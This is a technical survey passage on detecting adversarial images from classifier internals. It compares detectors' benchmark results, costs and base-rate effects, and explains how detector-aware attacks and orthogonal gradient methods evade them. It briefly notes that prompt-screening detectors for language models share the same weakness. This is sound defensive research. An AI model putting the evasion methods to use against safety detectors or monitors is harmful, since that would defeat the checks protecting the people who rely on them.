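On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, detectors trained and tested on the same attack classified 97% to 99% of images correctly, with AUROCs of at least 0.994. A single detector trained on six attacks reached at least 99.75% on each. In a harder test, the detector was trained on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested on attacks that do not, and then the reverse. Its accuracy was between 97% and 100%. Ben Hmida and Khan point out that all of these attacks were blind.

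The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 of its range, or about 76 brightness levels, almost ten times the limit in the tests of RLT. Changes of this size are usually easy to see. A stricter test would include images with equally strong random noise in the clean group.

The transfer results also seem to come from very few images. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/60, and the true positive rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each test used 30 clean and 30 attacked images. A detector that flags none of 30 clean images could still have a false positive rate of almost 10%.

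The method is also slow. Extracting a CIFAR-10 graph takes 16 to 21 seconds in the reported measurements and tens of seconds according to the discussion, although the main text gives 15 to 25 milliseconds. Each graph is about 5 megabytes. Ben Hmida and Khan recommend the method for investigations after the fact, where such delays matter less.

### Moving a detector to another network

Each of these detectors depends on the internals of one classifier. If the operator replaces the classifier, the new activations have a different meaning, and the old detector may be useless. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to transfer a trained detector to a new network.

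The detector takes the activations from four stages of the classifier and turns each set into a list of 128 numbers, which forms one node of a small graph. The similarity between two nodes determines how strongly they influence each other. A final network turns the graph into a score. To move the detector to a new classifier, the operator freezes the part that processes the graph and trains only the part that turns the new classifier's activations into nodes.

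The old classifier keeps running next to the new one. A small correction network compares the new node v with the corresponding node u of the old classifier and adjusts it:

v′ = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u))

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can move each of the 128 numbers by at most 0.1.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of network on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a dataset of photographs with few labels. They used between 1% and 100% of the new classifier's training data. Four detector-aware attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. The average AUROCs were:

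| Detector for the new network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Old detector without retraining | 0.299 |
| Moved detector without correction | 0.819 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 |

The old detector did worse than chance without retraining. With only 1% of the data, training from scratch did better (0.789) than GraphRectify (0.764).

GraphRectify's average AUROC gain of 0.037 over training from scratch comes almost entirely from SVHN, where the AUROC rose from 0.819 to 0.938. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.897 to 0.915. On STL-10, averaging the published values gives 0.776 for GraphRectify and 0.803 for training from scratch. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and STL-10 alone, the two methods are about equal.

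The comparison may also favour GraphRectify because part of it was trained for longer. On CIFAR-10, a detector built from scratch was trained on at most 12,800 clean images over five rounds, even when all 42,000 were available. The part that GraphRectify reuses had already been trained for ten rounds on the old classifier.

The attacks seem weak. A 100-step attack should have evaded the detector better than single-step FGSM, but it was easier to catch, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.836. This may be because the attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The reward for fooling the classifier can grow without limit, while the reward for evading the detector stops growing once the image looks clean to the detector. The extra steps of a longer search may therefore go mostly toward fooling the classifier.

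Another possible reason applies only to GraphRectify. Its software treats the nodes of the old classifier as constants when it computes gradients. If the attacks used the same code, they ignored how changing the image affects the old classifier, and therefore the detector's score. GraphRectify would then have faced a weaker attack than the detector trained from scratch, and would lose part of its advantage against an attacker who takes the old classifier into account.

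## Comparing and combining detectors

Published AUROCs for LID against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 range from 0.81 to 0.99. The detector, attack and dataset are nominally the same each time, so the spread must come from how each group set up its test. So a detector that scores 0.95 in one paper may well be worse than one that scores 0.90 in another.

Some of the variation in detection results comes from the classifier. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) tested the Mahalanobis detector against the Carlini-Wagner attack on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its AUROC was 0.959 on a ResNet and 0.874 on a DenseNet.

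Attack strength can matter even more. LID flagged 53% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images when Aldahdooh and colleagues let FGSM change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels, and 94% when they allowed up to 32. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack, though respected, changes images so much that detectors can easily spot them.

Papers also differ in which images they count. Feinman et al. and Craighero et al. put noisy images in the clean group, while the GraN tests used only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. Aldahdooh et al. discard failed attacks, but others keep them. Under one mild PGD attack, Aldahdooh et al.'s CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 43% of the images correctly, so discarding failed attacks can remove almost half of the adversarial group.

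Many detectors are also trained on the attack used to test them, which gives them an advantage. Training on a mixture of attacks doesn't remove this advantage if the mixture includes the tested one, so Ben Hmida and Khan avoid calling their own mixed training "attack-agnostic".

Methods from neighbouring fields are even harder to compare. Lust and Condurache (2020) point out in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* that researchers study ordinary mistakes, unfamiliar images and adversarial examples separately, and test each method only on its own field's problem.

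### The 2021 comparison

Aldahdooh and colleagues ran eight detectors on the same classifiers and attacks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 images in 200 classes). All the attacks were blind.

Five of the eight detectors use hidden activations: LID, NIC, DNR, SFAD, and Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and dropout variance. NIC checks how the layers relate to each other. DNR and SFAD train new classifiers on the activations of late layers and flag an image when these classifiers have low confidence. SFAD also flags an image when their label differs from the original classifier's.

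Feature squeezing compares the softmax output for an image with the outputs for simplified copies, such as one with fewer colours. NSS and MagNet use only the pixels and are not white-box detectors in the sense used here.

The table gives the average share of attacks detected, followed by the false positive rate, for 17 to 19 attack settings per dataset. All these attacks use the classifier's gradients.

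| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 53% / 2% | 46% / 4% | 49% / 9% | 31% / 2% |
| LID | 76% / 1% | 67% / 10% | 59% / 11% | 46% / 8% |
| DNR | 67% / 10% | 27% / 10% | 34% / 10% | – |
| SFAD | 90% / 11% | 52% / 11% | 50% / 11% | 35% / 16% |
| NIC | 100% / 10% | 79% / 10% | 86% / 10% | 100% / 10% |
| Feature squeezing | 95% / 5% | 44% / 5% | 35% / 5% | 29% / 5% |
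| NSS (pixels only) | 77% / 0% | 48% / 7% | 54% / 1% | 45% / 22% |
| MagNet (pixels only) | 79% / 0% | 10% / 1% | 40% / 0% | 1% / 1% |

NIC had the highest detection rate on every dataset, even though it was trained only on clean images, while LID and the density detector were trained on each attack before being tested on it. But its result on Tiny ImageNet is hard to believe: it caught 100% of the images from all 21 attacks tested, including four that don't use gradients. It may have detected a difference unrelated to the attacks, such as in how the clean and attacked images were prepared.

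Reading hidden activations did not guarantee good detection. On SVHN, NSS detected nearly as many attacks as LID with far fewer false positives, and on CIFAR-10 it clearly outperformed DNR.

The averages also hide opposite failures. Four attacks on CIFAR-10 show them:

| Attack | Density and dropout | LID | Feature squeezing | SFAD | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 16 levels per pixel value | 99.9% / 0% | 99% / 0.3% | 0.2% / 5% | 53% / 11% | 100% / 10% |
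| PGD, small total change | 10% / 2% | 48% / 25% | 71% / 5% | 30% / 11% | 75% / 10% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 21% / 5% | 65% / 21% | 56% / 5% | 88% / 11% | 62% / 10% |
| HopSkipJump (label queries only) | 28% / 7% | 88% / 11% | 84% / 5% | 96% / 11% | 68% / 10% |

Under the strong PGD attack, feature squeezing flags fewer attacked images than clean ones, probably because the attack makes the wrong prediction so firm that squeezing the image doesn't change it. The two detectors that measure distance from the training data catch almost all the attacked images. When PGD is allowed to change the image only a little in total, feature squeezing does better than those two detectors.

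LID and the density and dropout detector caught nearly all strong PGD images but missed nearly all images made on a substitute network, which for CIFAR-10 differed from the target only by an extra dropout layer. LID's detection rate fell from 99% to 1%, and the other detector's fell from 99.9% to 0.3%. The published false positive rates are the same in both tests, which suggests that Aldahdooh and colleagues did not refit the detectors to the transferred images.

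Rates at a single threshold don't show how a detector would perform at others. Against FGSM with changes of up to 32 levels, the density and dropout detector flagged 0.08% of the attacked images and 0.04% of the clean ones. Its regression evidently classified almost every image as clean, and another threshold might have caught more attacks. An AUROC would have shown whether its scores separated attacked images from clean ones.

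The comparison did not include a plain softmax threshold, a gradient-norm detector or a Mahalanobis detector, so it cannot be used to rank all the signals. It also describes the field as it was in 2021.

### Later comparisons

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, tested five of the same detectors under a stricter rule. They attacked each image in several ways, discarded the attacks that failed to fool the classifier, and counted the image as detected only if the detector caught all the rest. If a detector catches each of four attacks 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes this test on only 66% of the images.

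They also added attacks with new objectives, which they illustrated with two classes of points in a plane. The usual objective pushes a point into the wrong class, while one based on Gini impurity, a measure of uncertainty, pushes it to where the classifier is least certain. A detector trained on the usual attack was 71% accurate on that attack but only 62% on the Gini attack. When the detector was trained on the Gini attack instead, its accuracy fell from 87% on that attack to 63% on the usual one. Training on both gave 66% on the usual attack and 80% on the Gini attack, each lower than for a detector trained on that attack alone.

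Granese and colleagues found that some detectors did poorly on the image datasets under the stricter rule, and that training on attacked images no longer gave a clear advantage over training on clean images alone. These attacks were still not designed to evade the detector.

Most other later comparisons were made to introduce a new detector. *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior* (2024) reuses the 2021 code with slight changes and reports scores against FGSM of 0.68 for LID, 0.73 for density and dropout, 0.81 for NSS and 0.88 for its own detector. In 2021, LID had scored higher than density and dropout against FGSM on CIFAR-10, so the ranking of even the older detectors depends on the setting.

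In their main comparison, Yun and colleagues used the same classifiers as the earlier detectors, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet, which removed one source of variation. Ben Hmida and Khan compared their graph detector only with CIGA, another graph-based method, so their results don't show how it compares with LID or a Mahalanobis score.

### When combining signals helps

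If detectors fail on different attacks, their scores can be combined, usually by logistic regression. Let u be an image's dropout variance and s its sparsity, which is high when few training images are nearby.

Suppose that u and s are independent on clean images, each with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, and that attacks only shift their means. If the regression gives both the same weight, the AUROCs are:

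| Effect of the attack | u alone | s alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises u by 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Raises s by 2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Raises both by 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Raises s by 2, lowers u by 1 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The combination does better than either score alone only when the attack raises both. Against each of the first two attacks, one score fails completely and adds only noise, so the combination does worse than the other score alone but avoids complete failure. In the last row, the two scores offset each other.

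The last row resembles the continued version of BIM on CIFAR-10, which lowered density but rarely raised dropout variance. Feinman and colleagues' regression on both signals still reached an AUROC of 0.954 against this attack, so density evidently made up for the failure of dropout.

Feinman and colleagues concluded from ROC curves that the regression did better than a threshold on either signal alone. They published overall AUROCs of 0.855 to 0.926 for the regression but none for the single signals.

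The density results in Ma and colleagues' LID work give a rough idea of the gain on CIFAR-10. They used a similar network and also counted noisy images as clean, but their attack settings may differ.

| Attack | Density alone | Density and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM or similar | 0.649 | 0.722 |
| BIM, stopped at the flip | 0.684 | 0.811 |
| BIM, continued | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| JSMA | 0.858 | 0.915 |
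| Carlini-Wagner | 0.914 | 0.922 |

The combination is better against every attack except the continued version of BIM, where dropout uncertainty is lower for adversarial examples than for clean ones. This matches the example, though the two sets of numbers come from different papers.

### ENAD

Craighero and colleagues built ENAD, an ensemble of three detectors that read hidden activations: LID, Mahalanobis distance and a one-class support vector machine, which NIC also uses. Each detector scores four layers, and a logistic regression combines the twelve scores.

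The detectors mostly caught the same attacked images, but a substantial number of images triggered only one detector. On the DenseNets, the most useful layers also depended on the attack, with the middle layers working best against FGSM and the last layer against BIM.

The tests covered two classifiers, three datasets and four blind attacks, and each detector trained on the attack it would face. ENAD had the best AUROC in 22 of the 24 settings, including one tie. Its average AUROC gain over the best single detector in each setting was about 0.020 against DeepFool, 0.016 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, 0.006 against BIM and zero against FGSM, which the single detectors already caught almost perfectly. An operator who had to choose one detector in advance would gain more from ENAD, because the best single detector varied by setting.

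Improving one detector can help more than adding others. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance raised the support vector machine's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.902. Adding the other two detectors raised it only to 0.915.

Craighero and colleagues then trained everything on FGSM alone and tested it on the other three attacks. ENAD was now best in only 7 of 18 settings, while the support vector machine on its own was best in 9. The worst case was BIM on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet:

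| Training attack | LID | Mahalanobis | Support vector machine | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| FGSM | 0.315 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.603 |

LID scored clean images as more adversarial than attacked ones, and the regression, which had weighted LID based on its performance on FGSM, probably passed this error on to the ensemble. Craighero and colleagues describe ENAD and the support vector machine as robust against unknown attacks, which is generous for ENAD given these results. They acknowledge that choosing the weights may be infeasible when the attack is unknown, and suggest averaging or voting instead.

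### When attacks are rare

Most of these tests contain many attacked images. In ENAD's tests they made up a third of the total. In use they may be far rarer, and then most alarms are false even if the detector is good. If a share π of all inputs is adversarial, and the detector has true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the share of alarms that are real is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. If half the inputs were adversarial, 95% of its alarms would be real.

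If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Few of the detectors in the 2021 comparison come close to that rate on colour images. A rate that low is also hard to measure, because a test on 10,000 clean images would produce only about ten false alarms.

A second detector can help if it checks only the inputs that the first one flags. If it has the same detection and false positive rates and its errors are independent, 90 attacks and 250 clean inputs remain flagged, so 27% of the alarms are real. Accepting an alarm from either detector would instead catch 99.75% of attacks but nearly double the false positive rate, to 9.75%. Two detectors that use the same activations are unlikely to be independent, because both may flag an unusual but genuine image.

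### Cost at run time

The signals differ widely in how much computation they add to each classification. The first pass in the table is the one the classifier makes anyway.

| Signal | Computation per input | What the operator stores |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | One pass | A threshold |
| Gradient norm, last layer | One pass and a short formula | A threshold |
| Gradient norm, all layers | One pass and one backward pass | A threshold, or one weight per layer |
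| Monte Carlo dropout | T passes, often 20 to 50 | A threshold |
| Kernel density | One pass and a distance to every training image of the predicted class | Training activations from one layer |
| LID | One pass and distances to a sample of images at every layer | The sample or its activations, and one weight per layer |
| Mahalanobis distance | One pass and distances to the class means, plus a backward and a forward pass per layer if the detector adjusts the image first | Means, a covariance matrix and a weight for each layer |
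| Trained detector | One pass and a run of the second network | The second network's weights |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Dropout passes can run in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total computation. An ensemble takes about as much computation as its component detectors combined. In ENAD, the support vector machines account for most of the running time.

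Aldahdooh and colleagues rated LID and the density and dropout detector as slow to train but very light on storage and running time, because they assumed the operator has to save only the regression's parameters. They overlooked the training activations that both detectors need for comparison and the repeated passes that dropout requires. They rated NIC, the most successful detector in their tests, as demanding in training, storage and delay. It was too demanding for them to run on the transferred attacks, and its developers had measured that it increased running time by up to 28% on a ResNet-50.

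An operator can reduce the average compute per input by running a slow detector only on inputs that a faster one has flagged. If the faster detector flags 5% of inputs, running 50 dropout passes on each of these adds about 2.5 passes per input, averaged over all inputs. However, attacks that the first detector misses never reach the second, and softmax confidence, which needs the least compute of any first filter, misses adversarial examples that the model classifies with high confidence.

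## Tests in which the attacker knows the detector

An attacker who knows the detector searches for a mislabelled image whose score also stays below the detection threshold, whereas a blind attack accepts any mislabelled image. Most white-box scores are differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to the image would affect the score, as they can for the classifier's loss, and use both to guide the search.

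A high detection rate in a blind test doesn't rule out images that fool both the classifier and the detector. Suppose a million altered images within the permitted distortion are misclassified, and the detector flags 99.9% of them. A blind attack will probably produce a flagged image, but 1,000 images remain unflagged, and an attacker who knows the detector needs to find only one of them. Detectors that screen prompts for language models have the same problem.

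### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Three used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis, two compared statistical distributions, and two ran the classifier with blurring or random dropout. They tested on MNIST and, where the detector allowed it, CIFAR-10. Their attacks always aimed for a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder than causing just any wrong label.

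Each detector was tested first against a blind attack, made without knowledge of the detector, and then against an attacker who had the trained detector. A third test, against an attacker who knew only the detector's type and training method, was useful only if the blind attack had failed and the fully informed attack had succeeded. Otherwise, the third result could be inferred from the first two.

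Even under blind attacks, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed. All ten failed against the fully informed attacker. Robustness here means how much the attacker had to change the image. Five detectors added none, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Carlini and Wagner don't list the detectors in each group, but the last two are probably dropout variance and kernel density, which raised the required distortion most on MNIST. If so, the summary slightly understates how well dropout did, since it also raised the required distortion on CIFAR-10.

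Detectors could do far better in the blind test than in the informed one. One network trained to recognise adversarial examples caught 98.5% of the blind attacks on MNIST, but the informed attack succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distortion only 10% higher than on an unprotected classifier.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes a test of three detectors used together, including the kernel density score, in which an alarm from any one of them was enough to reject an image. Images made to fool one detector often fooled the others too, so the combination was not significantly more secure than the individual detectors.

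Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody yet knew of an intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. The failure of the ten detectors shows that the quantities they measured can take normal values on images that the classifier gets wrong. This is evidence against the signals as well as the particular detectors, though it doesn't prove that no such property exists.

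### The border pixels of MNIST

One of the ten detectors seemed to use such a property. Principal component analysis splits an MNIST image into 784 components, ordered by how much they vary among the training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial examples put unusual weight on the last components, which vary least. Carlini and Wagner repeated the measurement and also found a large difference in the last components, but none in the first.

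The cause was the black border of MNIST images, which exists because the dataset's makers centred smaller pictures of digits on a 28 by 28 grid. Components made up of border pixels hardly vary, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the total variance of the 784 pixels is at most 196, so the standard deviation along any of those 74 components is at most about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Typical attacks also change the border pixels slightly, and a change of 0.01 there is hundreds of billions of standard deviations, which almost any statistical test would detect.

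This difference is unrelated to why the classifier fails, and it disappears on CIFAR-10, whose images have no constant border. Even on MNIST, the detector missed adversarial examples that left the last components unchanged, because it relied on a quirk of the dataset that the usual attacks happened to disturb.

A nearly perfect result on one dataset is therefore a reason to look for such a quirk. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing on more than MNIST, because detectors developed using only that dataset typically failed on CIFAR-10.

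### How weak tests flatter a detector

Many developers now run detector-aware tests themselves. In October 2026 Vashagh and Razavi-Far justified theirs by noting that informed attackers had often bypassed detectors that looked reliable in blind tests. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also includes a detector-aware test. When such an attack fails, there may still be an evasive image that the search missed. The test therefore gives only an upper limit on the detector's robustness, and a poor search can make that limit far too high.

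In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) reduced the detection rate of four later detectors, including Dense-Layer Analysis, to zero at a false positive rate of 5%.

With changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, the success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues took from the original tests ranged from 2% to no more than 13%. In the new tests, they ranged from 83% to 100%.

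One of the two versions of the new attack succeeded against Dense-Layer Analysis 37% of the time, and the other 83%. A tester who had tried only the first would have reported that the detector stopped most attacks from informed attackers.

One of the four detectors uses rounded differences between neighbouring pixels. Although rounding blocks the gradient, it didn't protect the detector. A score that is hard to differentiate may hinder a routine attack, but images that evade the detector still exist.

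Tests that use only blind attacks also overstate the protection that blurring gives. One of the ten detectors from 2017 averages neighbouring pixels before classifying the image, and this undid 80% of the ordinary blind attacks. High-confidence blind attacks needed about three times the distortion to survive the blur. Attacks that took the blur into account needed no extra distortion.

Even specialists can misjudge how well a detector will work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) mentions a re-test of thirteen defences of various kinds, published between 2018 and 2020, all of which failed. One of them used a separate detector for each class, trained on attacked images. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the developers of this defence had designed their own detector-aware test well, and the re-testers at first expected the defence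 to hold.

### Tramèr's argument

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε would yield a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Readers can therefore check whether a published detection rate is plausible by comparing the classifier it implies with existing robust classifiers, which have a longer record of careful testing.

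In the proof, the classifier and the detector form one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x if it accepts x with the right label and if, for every image within distance ε of x, it either gives the right label or rejects. From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives a label. For an image x̂ that an attacker may have altered, it works like this:

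1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within distance ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose that the system is robust on x and that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The new classifier then always returns the right label:

- The search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it.
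- Every image in the search is within ε of x, because it is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x.
- Within ε of x, the system never accepts an image with a wrong label. Whichever accepted image the classifier finds, its label is right.

A number line shows why the distance has to be halved. Let x be at 0, let ε be 8, and let the attacker move the image to 4. A search within 4 of that point covers everything from 0 to 8, where the system makes no mistakes. If the attacker moved the image to 5, the search would have to extend 5 in each direction to be sure of reaching x, and it would also cover points between 8 and 10, where the system may accept a wrong label.

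Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid words are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid word into the other. But by picking the nearest valid word, the receiver can correct only one flipped bit.

### The inefficient classifier

The proof shows how to construct the classifier, but the search makes it impractical to run. For a 32 by 32 colour image and a search distance of 4 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values can take nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient-based search would be much faster, but it might miss the accepted images.

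Nobody can run the classifier that Tramèr constructs, but he argues that it still matters for published claims because robust classifiers appear to lack training data rather than computing power. Adversarial training already produces classifiers that label every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly but make errors on new images. Tramèr's construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and nobody knows how to turn extra computation into much better robustness. A very robust classifier would therefore be a surprise even if it took impossibly long to run. This step relies on current knowledge rather than a proof, as he acknowledges.

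He then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave error rates, he subtracted the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distortion of 4.0. The best classifier he knew of reached only 10% at half that distortion.

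The results for five detectors from earlier sections were:

| Detector | Dataset and permitted change | Robust accuracy implied by the published results | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
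| NIC | CIFAR-10, 4/255 per value | at least 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a more robust classifier than any that Tramèr knew of. He describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art. That description fits most of the 12, but for three of them the margin is only 2 to 7 percentage points.

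If such a result holds against every attack, it is also a breakthrough in classification that its developers did not recognize. Tramèr thinks the tests were more likely too weak, since most of them used blind attacks. In one detector-aware test on MNIST, the permitted change was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace the image with a genuine picture of another digit, which no detector should flag. The detector's good result shows that the attack used in the test was far from the worst case.

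The count is based on what the results would imply if they held against every attack. Some developers did not claim that they would and reported only how their detector performed against particular attacks, but Tramèr treats those figures as estimates of its worst-case performance.

The theorem also doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, or that any particular detector fails. It sets no limit on detection rates against blind attacks. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, which replace one area of a picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a distance in the sense the proof requires.

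Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, so detectors keep an advantage of a factor of two in the permitted change. This detector rejects an image if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepted an image with a wrong label at distance ε from the original image x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of the accepted image, so it would have the same wrong label. But it is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right by assumption, which is a contradiction.

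Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee for each accepted answer, fit this relation closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, their robust accuracies were 33% and 32%.

### Training detectors against informed attackers

Some developers have responded by training the detector on the attacks that would otherwise evade it. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) describe a method they call RADAR, which trains detectors first on blind attacks and then on attacks against both the classifier and the detector. These detectors are separate networks that take the image itself as input, so they are not white-box detectors, but the training method could also be used with hidden activations.

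Before the further training, the detectors separated blind PGD images from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00. Against detector-aware attacks with changes of up to 16/255, the average AUROC was about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and close to 0 on SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, because the detectors nearly always scored the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones. After the further training, the averages against these attacks rose to 0.98 or 0.99 on all three datasets, and blind attacks remained about as easy to detect. The classifier did not change, so its labels for clean images stayed the same, although the operator still loses some answers to false alarms.

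Tramèr's check gives a reason for doubt. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, almost no attack succeeded at a false positive rate of 5%, and the classifier got 6.6% of the clean images wrong. This implies a robust accuracy of at least 88% at 16/255 with the detector, and therefore that a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists. The classifier in Tramèr's 2021 comparison reached only 79% at 4/255, which is a much easier condition. Classifiers may have improved since, but the gap is large.

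The attacks that Lapid and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also generally succeeded less often as the permitted change grew, with a success rate of at most 17% across the limits tried. An attacker who may change each value by up to 16/255 may also use any smaller change, so a complete search can never do worse with a higher limit. The attacks at 16/255 must therefore have missed some images that would have evaded detection.

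Lapid and colleagues note that the attacker's progress stalled after a few steps and interpret this as resilience. Progress would also stall if the gradients had merely become unhelpful to the attacker. The detectors are probably more robust than before, but the near-perfect figures don't show by how much.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report more modest results. They leave the classifier fixed and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the true label of images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. At run time, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns a low probability to the classifier's label.

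The method also uses "activation signatures". The signature of a class is a set of up to 256 hidden activations that best distinguish genuine images of the class from attacked images that the classifier assigns to it. During training, the signatures steer the attacks towards images whose activations resemble those of the wrong class, because the verifier should learn most from the best-disguised attacks. The system does not need the signatures at run time.

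For comparison, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simpler detectors, each with an attack aimed at its own score. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Energy score | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.012 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.118 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.370 |
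| Verifier | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.799 |

The four simpler detectors all did far worse than chance, missing between 97% and 100% of the successful attacks. The verifier did much better, but it still accepted 57% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 51% on STL-10, at false positive rates slightly above 5%. The results were nearly the same for two other kinds of L-infinity attack, which the verifier had not been trained on.

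The detector did worse against an L2 attack with a distortion of up to 3.0. The attack evaded it in 96% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. Spread evenly, that distortion changes each color value by about 14 brightness levels in a 32 by 32 image, but by less than 5 in a 96 by 96 image, the original size of STL-10 photographs.

Removing the signatures raised the verifier's detection AUROC from 0.791 to 0.832 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.805 to 0.855 in the matching runs on SVHN. The version without signatures scored higher in all eight comparisons. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean images, but this matters less because the system takes its labels from the unchanged classifier. The detection benefit came from training on detector-aware attacks, without which the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010.

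These results easily pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10 they imply a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, and so a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that classifiers had reached by 2021. The results are more believable than RADAR's, but they may still be too favourable, because every attack had to produce a particular wrong label rather than just any wrong label.

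### What extra distortion is worth

Defenders can also argue that a detector is useful even if it only forces the attacker to make larger changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel made this argument for the softmax, and most of the detector-aware tests in earlier sections found some increase.

How much the increase in distortion helps depends on what else limits the attacker. The system doesn't have the original image, so it can't measure the distortion. Forcing the attacker to make visible changes gives anyone who looks at the images a chance to notice them, but it may not hinder the attacker at all if software handles millions of uploads that nobody looks at.

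The value of increasing the required change also depends on the starting point. Suppose people begin to notice changes of 8 brightness levels. A detector that raises the required change from 1 level to 5 makes it five times as large, but people still can't see any of the attacks. Raising it from 6 levels to 9 increases it by only half, but makes the attacks visible. This is why Carlini and Wagner gave less credit for increases on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where the changes came close to being visible.

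Extra computing time is less of an obstacle to an attacker. On a single graphics processor, the attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet.

Adversarial training also forces the attacker to make larger changes to the image, so it is a natural alternative to a detector. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, however, it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of change it wasn't trained on, and lowers accuracy on clean images. A detector that leaves the classifier unchanged avoids this loss of accuracy, except for false alarms, so it could be worth having even if it forces a smaller increase in distortion.

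The gain also has to be measured against a sensible baseline. One of the ten defences from 2017 kept only the first 25 principal components of each MNIST image and passed them to a small, fully connected network. Attackers needed nearly three times as much distortion to fool this network as to fool the same kind of network with all 784 components. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than either, and more accurate.

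## Adversarial prompts in language models

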